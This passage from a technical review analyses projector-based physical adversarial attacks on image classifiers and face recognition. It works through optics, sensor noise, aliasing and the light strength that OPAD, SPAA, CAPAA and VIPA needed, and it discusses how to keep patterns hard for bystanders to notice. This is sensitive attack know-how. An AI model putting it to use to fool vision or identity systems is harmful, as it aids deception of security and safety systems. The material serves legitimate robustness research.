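In the first row, each pixel of the classifier's input covers 4.3 mm of the object, more than twice the width of the 1.8 mm blur. Shrinking the picture therefore removes most of the detail that the lens would lose anyway. With the focus still at 2 m, defocus would halve the contrast of the finest remaining pattern once the object stood at about 2.9 m. In the last row, the blur covers 11 of the classifier's pixels, and little fine detail survives.

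Moving the object towards the camera causes more blur than moving it the same distance away. The blur circle is 51 µm at 1.8 m, compared with 42 µm at 2.2 m. A smaller lens opening reduces the blur. At f/8, the circle for the object at 2.2 m shrinks to 15 µm, and defocus leaves 93% of the contrast at 16 cycles/mm instead of 54%. Diffraction increases but still leaves 91%. The attacker usually doesn't control these camera settings and may not know them.

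Diffraction matters more for cameras with tiny pixels. Imatest describes a 108-megapixel camera with 0.7 µm pixels and an f/2 lens. At the pixel limit of 714 cycles/mm, even a perfect lens would pass only about 11% of the contrast. If software shrank the same picture to 224 pixels across, the lens would pass 98% of the contrast at the finest remaining frequency. An attacker whose pattern has to survive such shrinking therefore has little reason to strengthen it to offset diffraction.

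### How far to trust the blur formula

The disc formula ignores the wave nature of light. By Juergens's rule of thumb, the two descriptions start to differ from perfect focus at a focusing error of 2λN² on the sensor side, which is 8.6 µm for this lens. The example's error is 119 µm, about 14 times as large. *Manifestation of aberrations in full-field optical coherence tomography* (2021), a study of microscopes, shows that the wave calculation approaches the evenly bright disc when the defocus is large.

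The full calculation has no exact closed formula (Liang and Alonso, 2017, *Effects of defocus and other quadratic errors on OTF*), but a computer can evaluate it numerically. For this camera, it gives a first zero at about 31 cycles/mm instead of 29. At 5 cycles/mm, diffraction and defocus together leave 94% of the contrast.

Many researchers use a soft-edged Gaussian spot instead of a disc. *Point Spread Function Estimation of Defocus* (2022) justifies this because diffraction and interference give a real blur spot a bright centre and faded edges. A Gaussian spot with the same average spread as the disc also passes 95% at 5 cycles/mm, but at 29 cycles/mm it passes 16% while the disc passes nothing. An attacker who relies on such fine detail would need to know the shape of the blur as well as its size.

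Both models leave out factors that affect a real camera's image. *FlashReFocus* (2026) lists aperture shape, lens aberrations, objects that partly block one another, and processing inside the camera. Aberrations and odd aperture shapes usually matter most for fine patterns. Sharpening can help the attacker, because it can give a pattern more contrast in the picture than it had in the light reaching the sensor. Imatest notes that sharpening often lifts a camera's overall response at medium frequencies above the limit for a perfect lens.

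Experiments give some support to the idea that fine structure is fragile. Kurakin and colleagues found that perturbations computed in a single step survived printing and photographing more often than subtler ones refined over many steps. This process changed the pictures' colours and geometry as well as their sharpness, so the test does not isolate the effect of blur.

At the other extreme, *BlurNet* (2019) observes that smoothing a picture does not always stop an attack that looks like pieces of tape on a stop sign. Large patches consist mostly of low frequencies, which blur barely reduces. Mild defocus also often leaves the object recognisable. In *Light Lies* (Kim, Kim and Song, 2021), ordinary defocus did not change a network's correct labels for ten real objects. Blur of that size can therefore weaken a fine perturbation without impairing the classifier's normal performance.

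### The projector's pixels and lens

The projector also limits how fine a pattern can be. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used an SVGA projector, which has 800 by 600 pixels. If its picture is 1 m wide on the object, each pixel covers 1.25 mm, and the finest stripes it can draw repeat every 2.5 mm. When the example classifier receives the whole frame, the finest cycle it can register is 8.5 mm, so the projector can draw finer detail than the classifier can use. When a 30 cm object fills the classifier's input, the finest cycle is 2.7 mm, close to the projector's 2.5 mm limit.

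The surface also has to be near the distance at which the projector is focused. *Shadowless Projection Mapping for Tabletop Workspaces with Synthetic Aperture Projector* (2026) notes that projectors typically have a shallow depth of field and that blur varies across a surface that is not flat. The rule for blur on an object applies here too. For example, a projector with a 10 mm lens opening might be focused on the front of a basketball 2 m away. The visible edge of the ball is about 12 cm further back, and each point of light there spreads over 0.6 mm, or half a projector pixel.

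Close projection is harder. If the same projector focuses at 50 cm, its pixels shrink to about 0.3 mm on the surface, but on a part of the surface 10 cm further back, each point spreads over 2 mm, more than six pixels. *Focal Surface Projection* (2023) tested a special light modulator on a slanted surface between 50 and 60 cm away. The modulator made the pattern sharper than ordinary projection did, but some blur remained.

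Software can partly correct the blur by exaggerating fine contrast in the image file. This correction is limited because a projector can make a dark stripe black but cannot subtract the light that spills into it from the bright stripes on either side. Software also cannot restore a pattern if the lens passes none of its contrast.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues used blocks of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 or 32 by 32 pixels in different attacks, which reduces the problem by making the pattern coarser. For the 30 cm object in the example, stripes one pixel wide keep 54% of their contrast through the camera's defocus, compared with 97% for stripes four pixels wide and 99% for stripes eight pixels wide. By this calculation, 4 by 4 blocks would be enough for the camera's blur. The researchers do not report how much blur their equipment produced, so larger blocks may have been necessary, or they may have helped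 with other problems, such as small errors in aligning the projector and camera.

The attacks on a real metal stop sign in the perspective and ISO tests did not need blocks and updated single pixels instead. But traffic-sign classifiers often take pictures much smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, and one pixel in these can cover as much of the sign as a block does in a larger picture.

### Where the contrast is lost

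The multiplication rule shows which losses make a pattern more visible. Suppose the classifier needs 2% contrast at some frequency. The table gives the contrast the projector must send and the contrast that appears on the surface.

| Loss | Contrast sent | Contrast on the surface | Contrast in the camera's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Projector passes half | 4% | 2% | 2% |
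| Camera lens passes half | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Each passes half | 8% | 4% | 2% |

A loss in the projector weakens the pattern for both the camera and the eye, so compensating for it only restores the pattern on the surface to 2%. Compensating for a loss in the camera lens raises the pattern on the surface to 4%. An image reviewer sees 2% in every case.

In the example camera, diffraction and defocus together pass 94% of the contrast at the finest frequency of the whole-frame picture, so the surface needs about 1.07 times the contrast to make up the loss. For the 30 cm object, it needs about 1.8 times the contrast at the finest frequency and much less at coarser ones. A full-resolution crop could require more than 30 times the contrast, which is impossible unless the original contrast was very small. The attacker would do better to use a coarser pattern.

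Projector blur can still make an attack more visible indirectly, by forcing the attacker to use coarser patterns.

### What the eye, the camera and the classifier can resolve

Comparing a camera with an eye is easier when patterns are measured by the angle they cover. The frequency of a striped card held at arm's length is the number of cycles within one degree, given in cycles per degree. Moving the card twice as far away doubles its frequency.

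Diffraction limits the eye as it does a camera lens. A pupil 3 mm wide has a cutoff of 3 mm/0.00055 mm = 5,455 cycles per radian, or about 95 cycles per degree. The eye's other imperfections and the spacing of its light-sensitive cells lower this limit. Normal acuity on an eye chart (20/20) corresponds to about 30 cycles per degree. The table compares these limits with those of the example camera, for a person standing beside the camera.

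| Receiver and limit | Cycles per degree | Finest cycle on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens in focus, diffraction cutoff | 570 | 0.07 mm |
| Camera sensor, pixel limit | 121 | 0.3 mm |
| Eye with a 3 mm pupil, diffraction cutoff | 95 | 0.4 mm |
| Eye with normal acuity | 30 | 1.3 mm |
| Camera lens at the example's defocus, first zero | 26 | 1.5 mm |
| Classifier, 30 cm object fills its input | 14 | 2.7 mm |
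| Classifier, whole frame | 4.5 | 8.5 mm |

The camera can record finer detail than the eye can see, but the classifier in the last row receives far less detail than either. It can respond only to spatial frequencies below 4.5 cycles per degree, a range that includes frequencies at which eyes are highly sensitive to contrast. An attacker therefore cannot hide the perturbation from a person beside the camera by making it too fine to see, and has to keep its contrast low instead.

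This is one reason a pattern that is invisible in a file can be easier to see on an object. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, viewed from 50 cm, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 17 cycles per degree. On the object in the example, the same pattern has only 4.5. Even if its contrast is unchanged, the eye is more sensitive to it at this lower frequency.

The comparison depends on the lens, the crop and the bystander's position. With a 200 mm lens, the frame covers about a quarter of the angle, and the classifier's limit rises to about 18 cycles per degree. For a bystander about 15 m from the object, the finest pattern available to the whole-frame classifier reaches 30 cycles per degree, which a person with normal acuity could hardly resolve. Someone 1 m away would see the same pattern at 2 cycles per degree.

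### Changing the camera's distance

When a camera moves back, a pattern on the object becomes smaller in the picture. In the example, doubling the distance from 2.2 to 4.4 m increases the length of the shortest cycle that can reach the whole-frame classifier from 8.5 to about 17 mm. A perturbation made of 10 mm cycles would therefore reach the classifier at 2.2 m but not at 4.4 m, even with perfect refocusing.

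Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested this with their stop sign. The same projected pattern kept working after they moved the camera sideways and changed the zoom, and failed only when they zoomed out too far. This fits the calculation, but zooming out also makes the sign smaller in the image and brings in more background, either of which could change the label.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop fooling the classifier after a change such as being printed and photographed from a certain distance. This rate doesn't measure how much of the pattern's contrast reaches the classifier. A high rate could result from lost detail, or from a pattern that arrives at full strength but no longer lines up with the pixels the attacker computed it for.

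An attacker who wants a perturbation to work over a range of distances has to design it for the furthest one. If the example camera can be anywhere from 2.2 to 8.8 m away, only cycles wider than about 35 mm reach the whole-frame classifier at every distance. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) gives changes in distance, lighting and pose as the reason physical attacks are often more conspicuous than digital ones. The calculation supports this explanation for the pattern's width, but a wide pattern can still have very low contrast. Software that finds the object and enlarges it to fill the classifier's input removes much of the effect of distance, as long as the object covers enough camera pixels.

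Distance also explains why patterns close to the lens come out coarse. If the example camera is still focused at 2 m, a dot on a transparent sheet 10 cm in front of the lens blurs into a disc 8.7 mm wide, more than a third of the sensor's width. Contrast first falls to zero at only about three cycles across the frame. *Adversarial camera stickers* encountered this limit with dots on the lens itself, and *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) reports similar blur with a transparent display held close to the camera.

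### Sensor noise and rounding

Reviews of physical attacks often cite the sensor as a reason to make perturbations strong. Fang and colleagues write that the camera's physical properties easily erase a small perturbation, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) says that the perturbation must be large for a sensor to capture it. This argument is more convincing for detail at the scale of single camera pixels than for the coarse patterns that reach most classifiers.

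When software shrinks the example picture by averaging, each pixel of the classifier's input combines about 27 by 27, or roughly 720, camera pixels. If the noise in each camera pixel is independent, averaging reduces it by a factor of about 27. Noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 falls to about 0.07/255, far below a perturbation of 4/255. Colour processing and file compression can create noise that neighbouring pixels share, which averaging reduces less.

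The camera also rounds each value to a whole number (quantisation). In an even, noise-free area, this could remove a change smaller than half a step. A little noise prevents this. If the light raises every value by a quarter of a step and there is enough noise, about a quarter of the pixels round to a value one step higher than before, so the area's average still rises by about a quarter of a step. However, if the software rounds the shrunken picture to whole numbers again, a change smaller than one step can be lost then.

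Gnanasambandam and colleagues varied the camera's ISO, a setting that amplifies the sensor's signal and makes noise more visible. A perturbation they computed at ISO 800 also worked at 200, 400 and 1600 but failed at 3200, a failure they attribute to saturated pixels. Noise was therefore not the limiting factor between ISO 200 and 1600, although they tested only one kind of object and did not design the perturbation to be as faint as possible.

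### Aliasing as a possible exception

Patterns finer than the classifier's limit can disappear, as assumed so far, or appear as coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing causes the broad ripples sometimes seen in photographs of finely striped shirts. In principle, it could turn a pattern too fine for the eye to see into one that the classifier receives.

Stripes too fine for a person to see can appear as broad stripes when software shrinks a picture by keeping one pixel in every 27 and discarding the rest. Averaging the pixels instead removes nearly all of this effect. In the example, the stripes repeat about every 1 mm on the object, which gives 41 cycles/mm on the sensor. For a person beside the camera, that is 37 cycles per degree, beyond normal acuity. The shrunken picture would show them as 18 broad stripes. Moving the camera 4 cm closer would make the broad stripes vanish, and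 moving it 4 cm back would double their number.

Aliasing can also happen on the sensor. In most colour cameras, each pixel records only red, green or blue light, and neighbouring red pixels in a row are two pixel widths apart. Stripes imaged at 130 cycles/mm can then appear in the red values as a pattern of about 5 cycles/mm, coarse enough for the whole-frame classifier. The stripes on the object would repeat every 0.33 mm, or at 116 cycles per degree from the camera's position. That frequency is above the diffraction cutoff of a 3 mm pupil, so no contrast from the stripes would reach the retina of a person standing there.

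Many cameras have a filter in front of the sensor to suppress such patterns. The lens would also have to be focused to within about 2 cm, and a small change in distance would alter the result. A high-resolution print could reproduce stripes this narrow, but the 800-pixel projector would have to shrink its image to about 13 cm across to project them.

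## Projector experiments: how strong the light had to be

In a real room, the losses in the projector, on the surface and in the lens combine, and the attacker can only estimate them. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested OPAD under these conditions on a cardigan, a basketball, a coffee mug and a teddy bear. For each object, they targeted four wrong labels: "poncho", "wool", "buckler" (a small round shield) and "whiskey jug". They attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50 under both the l2 and l-infinity norms, for a total of 64 attacks.

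OPAD produced the intended label in 31 of them, or 48%. The table gives the successes out of four for each pair of object and target.

| Object | Poncho | Wool | Buckler | Whiskey jug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 16 |

The network and the norm affected OPAD's success much less than the object did. OPAD succeeded 17 times out of 32 against VGG-16 and 14 times against ResNet-50. It succeeded 16 times under the l2 norm and 15 times under the l-infinity norm.

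Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to the optics. Their supplement gives some support for this by listing the average change the camera recorded in one example for each object. The change was 5.8/255 for the cardigan and 3.2/255 for the basketball, although both attacks used the same norm and strength setting. The projector apparently changed the cardigan's appearance more, so the "easiest" object did not need especially little light.

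However, optics alone cannot explain why attacks succeeded more often for some target labels than for others. The projector can produce the same set of changes on the teddy bear whichever label the attacker wants, yet three of the four attacks aimed at "wool" succeeded and the other twelve attacks on the bear all failed. Three of the four successful attacks on the mug were aimed at "whiskey jug". A teddy bear resembles wool and a mug resembles a jug, so the decision boundaries for these labels were probably closer. Running the same 64 attacks on digital photographs of the objects would have helped to separate the effect of the optics from that of the decision boundaries, but the paper reports no such test.

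Every attack under a given norm also used the same strength setting, so the results don't show whether stronger light would have made any of the 33 failed attacks succeed or whether weaker light would have been enough for any of the 31 successful ones.

### The book tests

In a second experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected patterns onto a book, targeting 15 randomly chosen labels. They compared OPAD with the colour correction from Nguyen and colleagues' *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), keeping the rest of the attack the same. The earlier method applies one correction to the whole picture, while OPAD estimates each pixel's response separately.

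OPAD succeeded for 10 of the 15 labels, including all 3 for which the simpler correction succeeded. If the methods were equally good, the seven labels on which they differed would all favour the same method less than 2% of the time. The test used one object and one network, but it is good evidence that careful calibration lets an attack succeed at a strength where a cruder one fails.

The third experiment comes closest to testing how faint the light could be. The researchers tried to make the classifier label the book a "comic-book" or a "pretzel", with the strength setting α at 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. "Comic-book" needed a smaller α than "pretzel", as one would expect if a comic book lies closer to a book in the classifier's image space. The researchers describe both patterns as "not too strong but still visible", but this was their own judgement. Because they tried only four settings, the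 minimum α is known only roughly.

The values of α are also hard to interpret. The main paper defines α as the limit on the change in camera space, but the supplement lists it as the step size in the calculation. At α = 1, the supplement gives an average recorded change of 3.6/255 for the book. Over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that adds up to an l2 norm of at least 3, well above a limit of 1. So α ranks the attacks by strength but does not give the size of the recorded change.

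The recorded changes in the supplement's examples range from 2.1/255, for a metal stop sign, to 6.9/255, for a cardigan attacked with a different algorithm that recolours the picture. The stop-sign attack fooled a network trained on German traffic signs, which has far fewer labels than the ImageNet networks used for the other objects. Having fewer labels may have made the network easier or harder to fool, so the two figures don't show that metal signs need less light than cardigans.

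### SPAA's learned model of the scene

A year before OPAD, Huang and Ling (2020, revised 2022) claimed a "stealthy" projector attack in *SPAA* (Stealthy Projector-based Adversarial Attack). They tested it on 13 scenes against three classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-18 and VGG-16), with the projector and camera about 1.5 m from the object.

OPAD calibrates its equation with six photographs of a scene. Huang and Ling instead projected 500 sample pictures, photographed each one, and trained a neural network to predict the photograph from the projected picture. One part of the network learns where each point of the projection lands in the camera's view, and another learns what colour and brightness it will have there. The network also receives a map of the areas the projector's light cannot reach, such as the shadow behind a bucket.

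The attack starts from plain grey light and runs for 50 rounds. In each round, the network predicts what the camera would record, and the program checks two conditions:

- The classifier gives the target label a probability of at least 0.9.
- The l2 change from the grey-lit scene is at least as large as a chosen threshold.

If either condition fails, the program alters the pattern to raise the target's probability, and if both hold, to reduce the change. At the end, it keeps the pattern with the smallest change among those that fool the classifier in simulation. Huang and Ling also tried combining the two goals in one weighted sum, but alternating between them worked better.

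Although the method is designed for stealth, its size threshold sets a minimum, to make the pattern strong enough to survive projection and capture. Raising the threshold increased both the success rate and the change the camera recorded. Each percentage below comes from 130 targeted attacks, ten in each scene.

| Threshold | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Recorded l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
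| 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 6.3–6.6 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 7.6–8.1 |
| 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 9.3–10.0 |
| 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 11.2–11.8 |

The first increase in strength added far more successes than the last. On Inception v3, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 made the recorded change about 21% larger and added 34 successes, while raising it from 9 to 11 made the change 20% larger and added only one. Some of the remaining failures may come from targets that are too far away for this kind of pattern, or from errors that grow with its strength.

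### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Huang and Ling also ran untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success. At the lowest threshold, these worked in 84.6% of scenes against Inception v3 and in all scenes against the other two networks. At higher thresholds, they always worked. The percentages are rough because there were only 13 attacks per network. A method that works 80% of the time would succeed every time in about one of every 18 sets of 13 attacks.

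At about the same strength, an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, succeeds far more often than a targeted one, which requires a particular label. For two of the three networks, the untargeted attack already had a 100% success rate at the weakest setting. Fainter patterns might also have worked, but the experiment did not test them because it set a minimum size for the change.

OPAD's experiments leave the same gap because they tested only targeted attacks. Gnanasambandam and colleagues skipped untargeted attacks as too easy, since "one just needs to increase the perturbation magnitude". But because untargeted attacks are easier, an attacker can also use less light for them.

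### Why just-sufficient patterns failed

For comparison, Huang and Ling tried a two-step method. They first attacked a photograph of the scene digitally, then calculated which projector pattern should reproduce the altered photograph. The digital attack they chose normally stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. These barely sufficient changes no longer fooled the classifiers once they were projected and photographed.

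The three-pixel image from the start shows why. Its score has to fall from 160 to 115 for the label to change, and pixel changes of −10, −5 and +10 lower it by exactly that much. If the camera records only 90% of each change, the score falls only to 119.5 and the label stays the same. If the loss is known, making the pattern 11% stronger compensates for it, which requires only more projector output.

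Uncertainty about how much of the pattern will get through is a bigger problem. If the attacker knows only that it will be between 90% and 100%, the pattern has to be 11% stronger so that it still works at 90%. If all of it then gets through, the camera records an l2 change of 16.7 when 15 would have been enough.

An attacker therefore needs a safety margin beyond the decision boundary, and a less accurate model of the scene requires a larger margin. When Huang and Ling tested their model on 200 colourful, textured pictures, its predictions differed from the real photographs by an average l2 distance of 10.5, more than the whole change recorded in attacks at the lowest threshold. The errors are probably smaller for faint patterns close to plain grey, and much of the error may not affect the classifier.

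In one of their examples, the target probability in simulation was 0.9, but in the real photograph the classifier labelled a football "table lamp" with a probability of 0.63. The attack still worked, but a pattern with little margin in simulation might have failed.

Adding the same 0.9 requirement to the two-step method made some of its attacks succeed, but its targeted success was still only 20% to 41%. SPAA at a threshold of 7 produced a similar l2 change and succeeded in 68% to 92% of attacks. The digital step in the two-step method doesn't model the projector, so it can specify changes that the projector cannot make. In one scene it put part of the pattern in a bucket's shadow, where the projector's light could not reach.

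Targeted attacks need an extra margin because several labels may lie close together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, give the example of a teddy bear under a projected pattern meant to produce the label "rooster". The classifier may answer "hen" instead, which would be a success for an untargeted attack but is a failure for this one. Their method therefore pushes the target label's score well above those of the closest other labels.

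All these attacks thus use some extra light to make up for what the attacker doesn't know about the scene. A better model of the scene could reduce that extra light, as OPAD's book test suggests, but the attacks would still need the minimum set by the classifier and the feasible set.

### Several classifiers and a moving camera

SPAA computes a pattern for one classifier and one camera position. Li and colleagues designed CAPAA (Classifier-Agnostic Projector-Based Adversarial Attack) to fool several classifiers with a single pattern. CAPAA adds up the classifiers' losses and concentrates the changes on the parts of the picture that most affect their classifications. This keeps more of the pattern on the object, where it is more likely to stay in view when the camera moves.

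They tested ten scenes, each from the original camera position, from four other angles up to 30° away, and with two other focal lengths. The table shows the untargeted results, averaged over the three classifiers that SPAA also used. ΔE is a standard estimate of how different two colours look, applied here to the camera's pictures with and without the pattern.

| Threshold (ΔE) | SPAA: success | SPAA: recorded ΔE | CAPAA: success | CAPAA: recorded ΔE |
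|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 2.25 | 74.8% | 2.10 |
| 3 | 62.9% | 3.01 | 81.9% | 2.82 |
| 4 | 68.7% | 3.83 | 84.8% | 3.46 |
| 5 | 75.7% | 4.63 | 86.7% | 3.83 |

CAPAA beat SPAA at every threshold with a smaller colour change, even though SPAA was allowed a separate pattern for each classifier. But CAPAA still needed a 64% larger l2 change to raise its success rate from 74.8% to 86.7%.

Li and colleagues also tested versions of CAPAA with one feature removed. Removing the concentration on important regions left the average success rate at 82% but increased the recorded colour change. When they computed a separate pattern for each classifier, success at the lowest threshold fell from 74.8% to 51.6%, with almost the same ΔE. A likely explanation is that a shared pattern has to keep changing until it fools the most resistant classifier, so it fools the others by a comfortable margin.

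*VIPA* builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from 18 camera positions and requires the pattern to work from all of them. Han and colleagues tested it from 20 new positions in each of five scenes. On average, its untargeted attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for SPAA and 56.9% for CAPAA. Its targeted attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for SPAA and 18.8% for CAPAA.

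In three other scenes, they measured how much making the attack robust to viewpoint increased the colour change (ΔE). When they computed the pattern for a single position, untargeted attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time, with a ΔE of 1.45. When they used all 18 positions, success rose to 90.9% and ΔE to about 1.62. Targeted success rose from 10.2% to 51.5%, while ΔE rose from 1.39 to 1.59. Success rose substantially for a modest increase in colour change, at least by this measure.

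Stronger light barely helped a pattern computed for the wrong viewpoint. In the tests with five scenes, Han and colleagues raised SPAA's threshold, and its recorded ΔE in targeted attacks rose from 1.58 to 2.01, but its success rate stayed between 5% and 8%. Huang and Ling had found that the success rate rose steeply when the camera was fixed. From a new angle, the pattern falls on different pixels than the attacker planned, and stronger light does not correct the misalignment.

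VIPA requires the object to stay still throughout calibration and projection, and even a slight movement can force the attacker to start again. It also worked poorly on a basketball with deep brown or black areas. The basketball used to test OPAD was one of that method's easier targets, so the type of object is a poor predictor of difficulty unless we also know how its surface reflects light. Han and colleagues report that SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA all failed to get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen".

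### Newer classifiers and faces

OPAD and SPAA both used old networks. The original papers on VGG-16, the ResNet family and Inception v3 appeared at conferences in 2015 and 2016. The OPAD and SPAA results therefore do not show how much light an attack on a current classifier would need.

Li and colleagues tested CAPAA's patterns on four networks they had not used to compute the patterns. The success rate was 58% on MobileNetV3, 51% on EfficientNet-B0, 39% on ConvNeXt-Base and 29% on Swin Transformer. SPAA's success rate was only two to four percentage points lower on each. CAPAA's large advantage was therefore mainly on the classifiers used to compute its patterns.

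A pattern computed for one network often fails on another, so these lower rates do not prove that newer networks need more light. In a separate test on a teddy bear, Li and colleagues directly attacked a vision transformer and the three older networks. At the original camera position, CAPAA fooled the transformer in 75% of attacks and the older networks in all of them, with an average ΔE of 4.9. Across all camera positions, success against the transformer never exceeded 20%. VIPA's results are more favourable to the attacker. Two of its three classifiers, ConvNeXt V2 and a vision transformer, are newer designs, although its averages also include Inception v3.

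Face recognition systems compare a face with stored ones instead of choosing an object label. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) project patterns onto a face to impersonate someone else, and model how skin reflects the light and how the camera processes the picture. Their patterns contain eyes, eyebrows and a nose, which the attacker lines up with the real ones. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) reports that alignment caused negligible problems in 50 physical tests.

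They also asked 30 people to compare pictures of three attack methods and choose the stealthiest. This did not test whether anyone could tell an attacked face from an untouched one.

### "Stealthy" against "no"

Huang and Ling's claim of stealth and Gnanasambandam's "no" contradict each other less than they seem to. Huang and Ling write that subtle changes in light are not enough to fool classifiers because the path from projector to camera is complex, so their method makes the patterns stronger. By "stealthy" they mean that their patterns change the camera's picture less than those of competing methods and succeed more often, so a stealthy pattern can still be visible.

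Even this relative claim depends on the measure. One of the methods Huang and Ling compared with SPAA projects a single coloured square, which they describe as a strong pattern in the photographs. Yet its average ΔE was 2.4 to 2.5, lower than SPAA's 2.6 to 2.8 at the weakest setting. It also scored better on structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well a picture's structure is preserved. A small, obvious square can score well because it leaves most of the picture almost unchanged.

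The experiments also differ too much to compare the strength of their light directly. They mostly used different objects, rooms, target labels and networks, and different ways of setting the strength. Huang and Ling report distances on their own scale, and the OPAD researchers judged what was "visible" by looking at their pictures.

Neither group reports testing whether people could see the changes, in the picture or in the room, and neither do the CAPAA and VIPA papers. All four measure the change in the camera's picture but give no figures for the contrast on the object itself, which is what a bystander would see. The experiments show that light can fool classifiers with fairly small changes to a photograph, and that success usually rises with strength while the camera stays put.

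## Measurement: comparing physical distances with l2 and l-infinity

The projector papers report l2 and l-infinity distances between two photographs, while papers on digital attacks report them between two image files. The numbers also depend on where the researchers measured, which picture they treated as clean and how they averaged. Until these choices match, the published figures can't show whether a projected attack needs a larger change than a digital one.

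### Four places to measure

A researcher can measure a projected perturbation in the file sent to the projector, in the light on the object, in the camera's picture, or in the smaller picture that the classifier receives after resizing. The table follows two striped patterns through these four stages. It assumes sharp focus, camera values that are proportional to light and change a fifth as much as the projector's, and a surface that the camera records at 100/255. The coarse stripes are several classifier pixels wide, and the fine ones are one projector pixel wide. Resizing averages about 27 by 27 camera pixels into one classifier pixel, as in the earlier optical example.

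| Where the change is measured | Coarse stripes | Fine stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Projector's file | 20/255 | 20/255 |
| Light on the object | 4% of its brightness | 4% of its brightness |
| Camera's picture | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Classifier's input | 4/255 | Under 1/255 |

A digital limit such as 4/255 applies only to the classifier's input. Gnanasambandam et al. and Huang and Ling both measure the change in the camera's picture, but a bystander sees only the light.

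Resizing a picture also changes the l2 norm of a perturbation for reasons unrelated to visibility. Suppose a coarse perturbation changes every value in a colour photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels by 4/255. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, its l2 norm is 133. After software shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, the same perturbation has an l2 norm of 6.1, because there are fewer values to add up. The root mean square (RMS), which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, is 4/255 at both sizes, so it is better for comparing pictures of different sizes.

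Converting pixel values back into light takes more care because most cameras apply a tone curve when they save a picture, so pixel values are not proportional to brightness. With a typical curve, a rise from 100/255 to 104/255 means about 9% more light, rather than 4%.

### The clean photograph

A projector can only add light, so to darken part of an object, the attacker has to start with some projected light and remove part of it. The clean photograph therefore has to include that starting light. OPAD used a uniform grey of 140/255 and SPAA used 128/255. SPAA also used this light because its camera could be noisy in a dark scene.

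For the camera in the table, projecting a uniform grey of 140/255 adds 28/255 to every camera value. If the pattern then moves each value up or down by 4/255, the RMS distance is 4/255 from the grey-lit photograph but about 28/255 from a photograph taken with the projector off. The larger distance includes the uniform brightening. Gnanasambandam and colleagues note that most classifiers tolerate this brightening, so the smaller distance is better for studying what fooled the classifier.

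Two photographs of an unchanged scene differ because of random noise. If the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 2/255, the RMS distance between the photographs is about 2.8/255. Noise and a real change combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so a projected pattern that changes the image by 3/255 would produce a measured distance of 4.1/255. Averaging 16 photographs of each scene would reduce the measured distance to 3.1/255.

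Noise distorts the l-infinity norm more than the l2 norm, because the l-infinity norm is the largest difference in any single value. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and the largest difference from this noise alone would typically be about 13/255, which is more than many digital attacks allow. The problem mostly disappears if resizing averages hundreds of camera pixels into each value, as in the optical example.

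A slight camera movement can add even more. In a picture 224 pixels wide, where a vertical edge separates an area at 50/255 from one at 200/255, shifting the camera by half a pixel changes one column of pixels by 75/255. The RMS distance is then 5/255 and the l-infinity distance is 75/255, although the light has not changed.

Researchers can measure the combined effect of noise and movement by photographing the unaltered scene twice and calculating the distance between the two photographs. The OPAD and SPAA papers don't give this figure, so some of each distance they report may come from noise or movement.

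### What OPAD's distances mean

The OPAD supplement lists "normalized" l2 distances from 2.1/255 to 6.9/255. A caption in the paper describes them only as "the average l2 difference" between the original and captured images. They cannot be ordinary l2 norms over the whole image, because a norm of 4/255 would mean, for example, that one value changed by four steps and all the others stayed the same, which never happens between two photographs.

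The figure may be the RMS over all colour values, in which case 4/255 corresponds to an l2 norm of 6.1 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. It could also be the l2 norm of each pixel's change in red, green and blue, averaged over all pixels. An average of 4/255 would then correspond to an l2 norm of at least 3.5 for the whole picture.

The strength setting α is ambiguous, so it doesn't settle the matter. In the l2 examples, as in the book test, the recorded changes are too large for α to be a limit, but the attack's 20 steps could produce them if α is the size of each step. In the l-infinity examples, α is more naturally read as a limit, because it was 0.05, or about 13/255, and the recorded averages were 2.1/255 to 5.8/255.

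### What SPAA's distances mean

In SPAA's main results, l2 distances range from 6.3 to 11.8 and l-infinity distances from 5.1 to 9.7. Neither the paper nor its supplement defines either distance. Normally, the l-infinity distance is the largest change in the picture. Perceptron, a software library for testing how robust classifiers are, divides that change by the full range of values, so the result never exceeds 1. SPAA's figures exceed 1, so they must be on a scale of 0 to 255.

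The figures still do not fit the usual definition. If the largest change in the picture were 5.1 and the l2 norm were 6.3, that one value would account for about two thirds of the total squared change, and almost none of the 230,400 values that SPAA's camera recorded could have changed much.

The figures make sense if the program calculates both norms over the three colour values of each pixel, then averages each norm over the picture. For three numbers, the ratio of the l-infinity norm to the l2 norm ranges from 0.58, when all three change equally, to 1, when only one changes. In SPAA's main results the ratio is about 0.82 at every threshold. Li and colleagues, who include both SPAA authors, report ratios of 0.80 to 0.82 in their main comparison. Colour changes in random directions would give about 0.83.

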